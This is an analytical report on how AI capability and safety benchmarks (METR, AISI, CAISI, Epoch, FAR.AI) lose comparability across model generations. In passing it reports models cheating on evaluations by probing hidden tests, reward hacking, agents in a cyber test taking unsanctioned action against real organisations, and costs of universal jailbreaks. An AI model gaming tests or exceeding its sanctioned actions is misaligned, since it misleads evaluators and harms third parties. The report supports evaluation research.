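On 3 March 2026, METR corrected an error in its curve fitting. Its software had penalised steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. For the strongest models, this moved the point where the curve crosses 50% towards longer tasks. The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. It generally raised 80% horizons.

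Values published before and after that date do not belong in one series. The January value for Opus 4.5 is 320 minutes, and the corrected value for Opus 4.6 is 11 hours 59 minutes, about 2.2 times as long. If the correction lowered the Opus 4.5 value by the full 20%, the ratio would be 2.8. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or about four weeks of progress at the January estimate of the rate since 2024 and six weeks at the estimate since 2023.

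The January doubling times also predate the correction. The time horizons of GPT-4 0314 and Opus 4.5 are about six and a half doublings apart, so lowering Opus 4.5's by a third of a doubling would lengthen the doubling time by roughly 5%.

METR could fix this break without rerunning any models, because it only had to refit the curves to stored results. Readers can avoid the problem by taking all values from the same version of METR's page or recalculating them with its public code.

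The correction also drew attention to how little the data constrain estimates for the strongest models. METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, and its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 even though the results had improved. This happened because a few failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, which keeps it above 50% for longer tasks. The same change almost doubled the 80% horizon, to more than two hours.

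A few tasks can have a similar effect. Opus 4.6's horizon falls to 7 hours 11 minutes when tasks with public statements and solutions are excluded. Most of the difference comes from four AI research tasks on which Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100% of attempts, compared with 0% to 50% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any public tasks from the suite, and METR considers the high scores legitimate. The lower value is still within the model's confidence interval.

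### How reliable the human times are

METR has human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it estimated the rest. According to its analysis, about 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest are therefore likely to include many overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. Correcting for this might lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, but METR cannot rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction.

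These errors affect individual horizons much more than doubling times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data with uncertain human times and found that doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but it would multiply old and new models' horizons alike and leave the ratio between them unchanged. An error that grows with task length would change that ratio. METR may have introduced such an error by having stronger people time the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test without more data.

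The same proportional increase in time horizon can also represent different amounts of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty for models hardly increased between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, but rose almost steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Only the earlier rise, from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes to Sonnet 3.7's 60, included this easy range, so equal doubling times before and after Sonnet 3.7 would mean faster progress from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4.5.

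### Above 16 hours

METR's larger task set could measure the newest models for only a few months. In a February progress report, METR (2026) called it "nearly saturated". No task in it is longer than 30 hours, and measurements near the top of the range depend on just 31 tasks of eight hours or more. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it could give only a lower bound of 16 hours, and it warned that longer measurements were unreliable. The increase from Opus 4.6's 12 hours is therefore at least a third, with no known upper limit.

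With GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating became a larger problem than the shortage of long tasks. In June, METR (2026) reported that it had detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. In some intermediate submissions, Sol included code designed to reveal the hidden tests. METR calculated three 50% horizons from the same runs.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon, hours | 95% interval, hours |
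|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 | 5–40 |
| Leave out | 71 | 13–11,400 |
| Count as successes | over 270 | not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, so 11.3 hours is the value that formally continues the series. It would put Sol slightly below Opus 4.6. But a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, and the rule lowers scores more for models that cheat often. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which explains the very wide interval. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for solving a different problem from the one it was set.

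METR considers none of the three values robust. It used benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. That judgement may well be right, but because it relies partly on the trend, it cannot be new evidence for the trend. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, although METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

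When a horizon is too long to measure, some forecasters estimate it from capability indices. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) describes a rule of thumb that five points on Epoch's Capabilities Index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Using the rule beyond the measured range assumes that the relationship still holds there, which only longer tasks can test.

The same essay cites company data on real work. Models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, the latter figure adjusted by the essay's author. The horizons extrapolated from the index were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, while staff who know it can work much faster. A constant gap would not affect comparisons between model generations, but the essay argues that the gap is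 widening. Staff may also give more capable models harder work, so the company data don't track a fixed set of tasks.

### The November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, METR published longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

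That is a doubling time of about 110 days, between the January figures of 89 days since 2024 and 131 days since 2023. These numbers can show a slowdown or a speed-up only if they cover the same period and the same older models ran on the new tasks. The January changes alone raised GPT-5's time horizon by 55%, although the model had not changed.

The update also includes research tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, says that METR asked models to design new AI tests and that its staff found none of the tests useful. Later models can improve on this result, but like Gemini 3 Pro's zero on Google's new hacking challenges, it does not show how far current models differ.

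### What re-measuring requires

A METR evaluation takes about 1,000 runs per model, so measuring 14 models takes about 14,000. The runs for one model could finish in a day, but an evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks because the software breaks, tasks need repairs and people have to review suspected cheating. METR does not have the capacity to test every release even once, and by mid-2026 it had not published a time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

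Timing people gets harder as tasks get longer. If three people each complete a 40-hour task, one data point takes 120 hours of skilled work, and anyone who fails adds hours without adding a successful time. In a comment on the post *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the original study's authors said the team had made the fewest tasks it could while keeping the margins of error acceptable. In January, METR more than doubled its number of long tasks, but the number with human times fell from six to five.

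Old models also have to remain available. METR ran GPT-4 0314 and o1-preview on the new tasks with the old software before OpenAI retired them, and it cannot run them on a later task set unless OpenAI restores access. That loss would matter little if the later tasks were much longer, because GPT-4 would fail nearly all of them. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 would be more useful because they can complete some long tasks and already have Time Horizon 1.1 estimates. METR can use them only while their developers keep the same snapshots available.

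## What the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers can still track

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, tests models from many developers on its own hacking tasks, so its results continue when a developer retires a test. By the end of 2025, it had studied more than 30 leading AI systems. It measures hacking ability with a suite of short tasks and simulated attacks on whole networks. By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had solved the longest tasks in the suite and completed both simulated attacks.

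### Narrow tasks and their doubling time

In AISI's narrow cyber tasks, a model finds and exploits a weakness in a self-contained system, such as a web application. AISI converts the results into a time horizon, as METR does for software tasks, but focuses on an 80% success rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at 16 minutes, with at most 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest.

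AISI's estimate of how fast the horizon is growing has risen sharply. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, which would make it 2.8 times as long after a year. In February 2026 it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. At that rate, the horizon would be 5.9 times as long after a year. AISI gives a starting point only for the later estimate, so some of the change could come from a difference in the periods covered. Leaving out any one model from the later estimate gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model explains the change. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data for the same success rate and a similar period.

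Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were then well above both trends. AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend, and its suite is poorly suited to settling the question. Only six of its tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI lifted the token limit. To estimate the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 80%, testers need long tasks that it sometimes fails, and the suite has none for Mythos Preview. AISI had published no newer doubling time on its blog by 25 November 2026.

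### The limit of 2.5 million tokens

AISI gives every model the same token limit so that scores stay comparable. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon for them. But the limit lowers the scores of newer models more than those of older ones, so the series understates progress.

One cause is the length of the tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person needs. A token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and older models would have failed most of those anyway. Newer models also make better use of a large budget. In tests by AISI and the security company Irregular, reported in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, recent models could make use of budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size, while older ones gained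 less. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens.

For the strongest models, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. The higher figure is probably an extrapolation, because in May the suite's longest task took 12 hours. Among models released over the preceding year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the higher limit, which would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9.

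The series with the low token limit shows how much more each generation can do with the same number of tokens. Estimating what a well-funded attacker could achieve requires a higher limit, and AISI now tests leading models at several limits. An attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, so five attempts at each of the suite's 96 tasks would cost roughly $4,800 per model, which is modest for a government body.

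AISI also keeps a fixed core of tasks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed ones on 70 of the 96 tasks so that older results remain usable. When AISI repeated the comparison on all 96 tasks with the 50-million limit, each open model still matched the same closed models, so the larger test did not change this conclusion. However, only 8 of the 70 tasks are at expert level, so each accounts for 12.5 points of the score at that level.

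### The Last Ones, a 32-step attack

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out an attack from start to finish. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from exploring a company network to taking it over. AISI estimates that an expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

At first, AISI could compare models only by the average number of steps they completed, because none finished all 32. Opus 4.6 averaged 16. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 runs. Those three runs account for 96 of about 220 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average. Most of the rise in the average came from the three complete runs.

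In May, AISI added results for GPT-5.5 and a newer snapshot of Mythos Preview. The table also includes Cooling Tower, a range that represents an attack on industrial equipment.

| Model | The Last Ones, average steps | The Last Ones, complete runs | Cooling Tower, complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 | none |
| Mythos Preview, earlier snapshot | 22 | 3 of 10 | none |
| GPT-5.5 | chart only | 3 of 10 | none |
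| Mythos Preview, newer snapshot | chart only | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Ten runs give only a rough estimate of how often a model finishes. If two equally able models had ten runs each and completed nine in total, a split at least as uneven as 3 and 6 would occur about 37% of the time. The results on The Last Ones alone don't establish that the newer snapshot was better than the earlier one or GPT-5.5. Its completions of Cooling Tower, which no other model had completed, strengthen the case that it was.

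AISI can compare recent models with much older ones only up to 10 million tokens, the limit it set for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7. It allowed recent models up to 100 million. No model has finished The Last Ones with less than 30 million, so the older models' results show only how far they got within their limit.

AISI warned in April that ranges without defences would soon fail to separate the strongest models, and it is building harder ones with active defenders. Changes in how models behave under test could affect both old and new ranges. In July, AISI reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability tests. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) likewise notes that models increasingly exploit loopholes. In October, AISI described security changes to its testing, after agents in a routine cyber test took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. If those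 changes restrict tools or connections that earlier models could use, earlier and later scores may not be comparable.

### Two snapshots called Mythos Preview

Anthropic presented Mythos Preview as a leap in the ability to find and exploit software flaws. Sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 did equally well on a range of tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) traces much of the disagreement to a shared name and to saturated tests.

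Some testers had used an early snapshot of Mythos Preview, and others had used the stronger version that Anthropic gave to its partners on 7 April. The early snapshot and GPT-5.5 each completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs, while the April version completed it in 6. Someone who compared AISI's first result with GPT-5.5's could reasonably conclude that the two models were level, but that conclusion applied to a snapshot the partners did not have. The mistake was easier to make because AISI published the early snapshot's results after Anthropic had announced the release.

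Saturation hid the difference between the two models even from people who tested the April version. Scores were near the maximum on many of the tests they first used, and Epoch says that Mythos Preview essentially saturates Cybench and CyberGym. Its 83% on CyberGym leaves less room for improvement than it seems to, because Epoch found that about 5% of the flaws in the test are described too vaguely to identify, and it suspects that the true maximum is below 95%. Newer tests with more room, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, showed a large gap between the models.

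Epoch combined about fifteen hacking tests into an index, using a variant of the method behind its Capabilities Index. On this index, the April version of Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Mythos Preview appears to lead GPT-5.5, but the intervals overlap, so the size of its lead is uncertain.

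To build the index, Epoch read AISI's scores off charts, took others from public leaderboards and developers' system cards, and wrote to some of the people who had made the tests. ExploitGym's makers estimated that only 60% to 70% of its flaws allow the attack that the test requires, so Epoch treated 65% as a perfect score. It left out the three completions of Cooling Tower because AISI had not published the average number of steps. It entered the old and new versions of OpenAI's capture-the-flag challenges as separate tests to avoid the false drop that a single series would show.

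The index mostly measures how well models exploit known flaws. Epoch found no unsaturated test of how well models find flaws in source code, so it counted the flaws publicly recorded for 21 organisations. The number of serious flaws exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April 2026 and by 262% in May. However, Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to look for flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones with the same spending. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

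### CAISI's common scale

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, compares model generations by placing them on a common scale. It evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, in November 2025. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and judged it about eight months behind the leading models. Three months later CAISI published *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), about another Chinese open-weight model.

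The scale uses item response theory. A model that scores 400 points higher has ten times the odds of solving a task. If the weaker model has a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, the stronger model has odds of 10 to 9, or about a 53% chance.

Like Anthropic's index, CAISI's scale allows tests to change without discarding old results. CAISI's predecessor, US AISI (2024), used Cybench to test OpenAI's o1. CAISI now classes Cybench and CVE-Bench as historical benchmarks. Results on them still count towards the scale, but CAISI reports newer models' scores on ExploitBench and CTF-Archive, a set of 285 difficult hacking challenges.

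Some models' positions on the scale rest on weaker evidence than others. NIST based its preliminary cyber score for Kimi K3, a later Moonshot model, on only the 41 tasks of ExploitBench, and gave it a wider margin of error than other models' scores. When only those tasks are used, a model unusually good at building exploits could score too high on a scale meant to cover hacking in general.

CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI found the same on its narrow tasks, although GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones. The two testers used largely different tasks, so the match with Opus 4.6 probably doesn't depend on the quirks of one test.

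Expressing a gap in months also makes it easier to compare results across tests, because testers only have to find the older model that does equally well. AISI estimates that the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones shrank from 6 to 10 months in 2025 to 4 to 7 months. But the possible values of the lag depend on when developers released the closed models, and it can shrink simply because the leading developers released nothing better for a while.

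CAISI's results also help clarify the dispute about Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview captured 57.2% of the available flags and GPT-5.5 captured 40.7%. On CTF-Archive, GPT-5.5 led by 70.5% to 65.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. Mythos Preview's clear lead was in building exploits, as Epoch had concluded, and CTF-Archive alone would not have shown it.

### What outsiders cannot repeat

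Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. According to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest results. Some depend on Anthropic's internal test software or its own methods, and others on large computing budgets or settings that the public cannot use. The researchers found similar practices at OpenAI and Google, but judged that Anthropic disclosed more about comparisons between models. At the time, outsiders could not repeat even the simpler tests, because Anthropic had shut down both models for all users in response to a US export control directive.

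Public tests can also give different results when different organisations run them. The next table compares the ExploitBench results in Anthropic's Mythos 5 card with CAISI's results. Anthropic's card gives average steps, shown here as a share of the 16 steps.

| Model | Anthropic | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 61.9% | 57.2% |
| Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 38.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.8% | 40.7% |

CAISI and Anthropic both found a large lead for Mythos Preview. But their scores for GPT-5.5 differ by 13 points, so it is well behind Opus 4.8 in one column and slightly ahead in the other. CAISI wrote its own version of the test software, prompted models to continue when they stopped early, and tested these three models with the filters around them switched off. If Anthropic did any of this differently for GPT-5.5, that could explain the gap. Comparing GPT-5.5's score from one organisation with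 its successor's from the other could misstate the difference between the two models by 13 points.

CAISI had special access to the models with their filters off, but it did not test helpful-only versions, so the models' training to refuse dangerous requests may still have lowered their scores.

Retired models are another obstacle, as METR found when it remeasured its series. Open-weight models avoid this problem because, as AISI points out, providers cannot change or withdraw them after people download them.

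AISI keeps its tasks private, which helps keep the answers out of training data. But nobody else can run an older model on those tasks or check AISI's grading, so the public has to trust AISI's results much as it has to trust a developer's. AISI has less reason than a developer to make a particular model look good.

### One set of tests for several developers

Outsiders can also compare models directly if several developers use a test that none of them owns, such as Irregular's CyScenarioBench, in which models carry out whole attacks. Irregular confirmed to Epoch that results from different companies are comparable. Anthropic reported 36.7% for Mythos 5, 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Opus 4.8, while Meta reported 0% for Muse Spark. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of the 13 challenges in the second version of Google's key skills benchmark, which Epoch identifies as the same test. Google's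 report gave little context for that zero, but the other developers' scores show that some models released about half a year later could complete such attacks.

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in 2026 to run 17 tests on models from many developers. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the first results for reward hacking, in which a model exploits loopholes to score well without doing the task. Across 25 scenarios, the rate of reward hacking was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini's gap from the other two is too large to come from one or two scenarios, but the gap between Astra and Opus 5.5 could come from just one, because a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%.

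Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest failure rate on prompt injection, at 2.3% within 15 attacks, which supports Mowshowitz's view that it resists such attacks unusually well.

Gray Swan says that it pays for these public tests itself and controls the findings, but it also does business with the developers it ranks. It advertises private red teaming in *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* and names Anthropic and OpenAI as users of its platform. It developed 12 of the 17 tests with Nvidia, whose Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the worst prompt-injection score, at 94.3%, so there is no sign that the partnership protected Nvidia on that test. Fakti.bg reports that those 12 tests were new at the launch. At most five tests could therefore have earlier results for comparison, unless Gray Swan runs the new ones on older models.

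FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, started its AI Security Leaderboard in July 2026 to measure how well safeguards resist jailbreaks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) objects that developers usually compare a model's safeguards only with those of its predecessor, which doesn't show how they compare against a common standard. FAR.AI instead estimates what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, which it defines as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. It tried 1,000 random and 500 expert-guided combinations of known techniques on each of four models, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). The estimated cost was about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and put the cost for each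 above $14,200.

The leaderboard therefore started with two of its four models at the top of its scale. The $14,200 is a lower bound that depends on how long FAR.AI searched, so it cannot show which of the two has better safeguards or how much a successor improves on either. FAR.AI's announcement names no sponsor for the leaderboard. The FAR.AI newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) describes earlier work with OpenAI and Anthropic to fix weaknesses it had found in GPT-5 and Opus 4. That work may partly explain why these companies' newer models held up, and it may also have prepared them for FAR.AI's methods.

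FAR.AI calls its standard Version 1.0 and plans to raise it as attacks improve. It also keeps some attacks secret, which makes it harder for developers to train against them but prevents others from repeating the full test. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, has similarly published 500 of the more than 1,010 adversarial prompts in its *Fortress* test and kept the rest private.

Frequent updates can make a leaderboard's scores hard to compare over time. The security company F5 updates its *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* monthly. Between two editions in 2026, one of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models fell from 91.03 to 73.31, and two others lost 11 and 15 points. Alibaba has published the parameters of these models, and downloaded copies do not change from month to month, so new attacks or a new scoring method are likelier causes than changes to the models.

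## Proposals for keeping old and new tests connected

### Running the same models on both versions

When a leaderboard changes its attacks or scoring, its operator can keep the results comparable by running several of the same models, called anchor models, under both the old and the new method. Zhu and colleagues recommend this whenever readers will want to continue the old series after a benchmark is revised. In their procedure, the maintainer uses the same tasks for both runs where possible, then reports how far each score moved, how closely the two rankings agree and which models changed places.

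If the anchors' scores all move by about the same amount and their ranking holds, the maintainer can present the two versions as one linked series and publish the anchor results with it. Otherwise the versions should remain separate. Suppose three anchors score 40, 60 and 80 before a developer repairs a grader, and 44, 65 and 84 afterwards. A reader can then allow for a shift of 4 or 5 points. If the anchors instead score 44, 78 and 70 after the repair, no single correction will convert old scores into new ones.

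METR's re-measurement, the fullest bridge among the cases so far, would fail this rule because the published values changed by between −57% and +55%, even though the ranking stayed the same. Anthropic's update of its multimodal virology test would also fail because Opus 5 and Mythos 5 swapped ranks, but a reversal this small could be due to chance. With only two anchors, the old and new rankings can only be identical or reversed. A useful bridge needs more than two anchors, as well as repeated runs to show how much the scores vary by chance.

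The rule works better for repairs and small revisions than for replacing a saturated test with a much harder one. In the earlier example of item response theory, the weaker model scored 71 points lower on the hard test than on the easy one, and the stronger model scored 27 points lower. The rule would therefore separate the tests, even though both measure the same ability. Relating their scores requires a common scale, such as the one a capability index uses.

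Even with a common scale, comparisons that rely on a saturated old test are imprecise. On a test of 100 equally difficult tasks, the margin of error for a model's estimated ability is about three times as wide at a score of 99% as at 90%. Developers can avoid this by introducing the new test while their best models still fail a tenth or more of the old one. They can also use older models to link the two tests, provided that these models don't all score zero on the new one.

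Zhu and colleagues write mainly about agents that do ordinary tasks, and they say that applying their argument to safety tests needs further study. For example, an anchor may refuse more often under the new configuration, which would lower its score even if the tasks were no harder.

### A matched comparison of coding agents

*V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) separates safe behaviour from inability. It tests whether coding agents cause harm during software work, for example by leaking passwords or running untrusted code. Each of its 212 risky tasks has a harmless twin that involves similar work. The benchmark scores a model on a risky task only if the model completes the twin in all four attempts, since a model that can't do the work will look harmless. The task counts as compromised if the model causes harm in any of four runs.

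To compare two generations, they kept only the combinations of task and scaffold on which both models had passed the twin.

| Older and newer model | Matched combinations | Harm only from older | Harm only from newer | Harm from both | Harmful runs where both caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3.8-27B | 812 | 310 | 5 | 388 | 96.1%, then 76.2% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 | 719 | 227 | 7 | 176 | 95.0%, then 76.6% |
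| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol | 812 | not given | not given | 465 | 93.6%, then 89.0% |

Opus 4.6 caused harm in 403 of the 719 matched combinations (56%), and Opus 4.8 in 183 (25%). The rates without matching are almost the same, because the two models could do nearly the same tasks. Matching matters more for the Qwen models, where it reduces the apparent improvement from 44 points to 38. The paper reports 812 matched combinations for Qwen, but the two models qualified on 922 and 977 of 1,060 combinations, so they must share at least 839. The researchers may have applied a further restriction or used an older count.

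Feng and colleagues describe these comparisons as conditional on the observed outcomes and warn that they do not isolate the effect of training. The models' settings also differed. With one scaffold, Opus 4.6 ran without extended thinking and Opus 4.8 ran with it. When they switched thinking on for Opus 4.8 in a separate check, the share of harmful runs fell from 27% to 23%, though the temperature setting, which controls randomness, changed at the same time. An effect of that size could explain only a small part of the improvement between the two Opus models. In the GPT comparison, one scaffold requested medium reasoning effort from the older model and low effort from the newer one, which may have hidden some progress.

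The scaffold can affect results more than the model generation does. GLM-5.3 caused harm on 28% of eligible tasks with the simplest scaffold and on 77% with OpenAI's Codex, while Kimi K3 caused harm on 40% and 44%, respectively. GLM-5.3 therefore looks safer than Kimi K3 with the simplest scaffold but much less safe with Codex. If a bridge used a different scaffold for each version of a test, researchers could mistake such a reversal for an effect of the new tasks.

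Two features of the design limit its use for dangerous capabilities. Matching removes every task that only the newer model can do, which are the ones that would show a new capability. The researchers also adjusted their tasks until a small Qwen3.5 model usually caused harm on them, with documented exceptions. Selecting tasks that an older model fails can favour its successors, as with OpenAI's Production Benchmarks. Here it would most plausibly favour the newer Qwen models.

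### An audit that depended on old models

*The Moving Target* shows what researchers can learn when every old model remains available. It covers twelve open-weight models, three successive generations each from the Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma lines. The researchers gave every model the same 200 questions from each of five tests of truthfulness, fairness and safety, and averaged the scores over three phrasings of the prompt.

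Scores changed by an average of 8.0 points from one generation to the next, compared with 2.2 points in a simulation with no real change between generations. The newer model scored lower in 19 of the 40 comparisons. On the truthfulness test, three successive Qwen models of about the same size scored 42.5%, 51.3% and 24.7%. The third scored almost 27 points below the second, so it would have been wrong to assume that it would score at least as well.

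The results apply to small, compressed models, and four of the five tests were nonstandard variants. The audit also can't show why the scores changed, since developers altered training data, model size and prompt formats between generations. But it shows that the direction of change is hard to guess without rerunning the same test.

Every model answered the same questions, but the researchers saved only the total for each test. Nobody can run the McNemar test on those results, because it requires counting the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. The researchers have since changed their software to keep individual answers, and developers could do the same with almost no extra work. If Anthropic had published results for each Cybench challenge, readers could have recalculated every older score using only the final 35 challenges.

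### What the reporting schemes cover

Several groups have proposed standard formats for reporting test results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), by McCaslin and colleagues, is a standard for chemical and biological tests with 28 criteria in six categories. The criteria on the exact model version, the safeguards active during testing, the elicitation and the number of runs would help readers judge whether results from two releases are comparable. Another criterion covers predictions of near-term performance, which readers could check against the next model's results. The summary checklist has no item for the scores of earlier models or for tests the developer has dropped. However, STREAM requires developers without a suitable human baseline to provide another comparison point, which could be an older model.

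Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of spring 2025. They combined the alternative criteria for human and automated grading, and for tests with and without a human baseline, which left 23 criteria. Each of 16 criteria was partly met by at least one report, and no report met any of the other seven. No report contained an example question, full details of elicitation or a concrete statement of what results would have changed the developer's conclusion.

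Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models and showed that it was somewhat better on every test, but gave no human scores. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, they found that the model had also beaten the experts on three of the six tests and had plausibly matched them on the rest. Earlier models' scores show the direction of change, but a human baseline helps readers judge how much a given score matters.

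Running the same models on two formats of a test can reveal differences that one format misses, as Reed and colleagues show with SecureBio's virology test. In the o3 card, o1 and o3 both scored 59% on the version with one correct answer per question. When SecureBio ran both models on the harder version with several correct answers, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have saturated at 59%, far below the maximum. The question sets differed slightly, so the format may not explain the whole difference.

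Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose that evaluators state when a result will become obsolete and whether they will repeat the test. A result might expire, for example, after substantial further training or a change in how people use the model. None of the 20 evaluation reports they examined contained such criteria. Their proposal covers results, but developers could apply the same idea to tests by announcing in advance the score at which they will retire a test and the models they will run on its replacement. Outsiders could then check whether a developer retired a test as planned or because it was convenient.

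*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with an optional field that marks a benchmark as maintained, deprecated or superseded. This field is the closest thing to a public notice of retirement. The system also flags differences in test setup and disagreements between organisations' reports of the same score. But if nobody fills in the field, it doesn't appear, and readers still can't tell a retired test from a forgotten one.

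Reuel and colleagues applied their system to about 102,000 published results. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Basic settings needed to repeat the test were missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. Better reporting would make many existing scores easier to compare, but models that nobody ran on the new test would still have no score on it.

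### Legal duties

A law or code could preserve comparisons through three duties: publishing results comparable with earlier models' results, announcing dropped tests, and keeping old tests working. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a safety and security chapter for developers that sign it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories must keep detailed records of their safety work for at least ten years. They must also publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports if this would reduce risks, unless the model counts as "similarly safe or safer".

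A regulator can use a ten-year-old record to check an old score, but the old test can be run on a new model only if the developer has also kept the tasks, the grader and the software.

According to the wiki article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories of the code may skip independent external evaluation if they show that a model is similarly safe to one that already complies. They show this partly through comparable benchmark performance, and the necessary information is usually available only for models from the same developer. A developer that wants the exemption therefore has a reason to run its old and new models on the same benchmarks.

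Saturated benchmarks would make such an exemption easier to obtain. o3 would have looked no more capable than o1 based on the virology scores in the o3 card. The comparison protects the public only if a more dangerous model can still score higher on the benchmarks and the developer also considers other differences between the models, such as architecture.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also set safety rules for developers of the most capable models. The three duties are worth checking separately in both laws, because a duty to publish test results with every model would not by itself require a developer to use the same test twice.

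### Cost, secrecy and false reassurance

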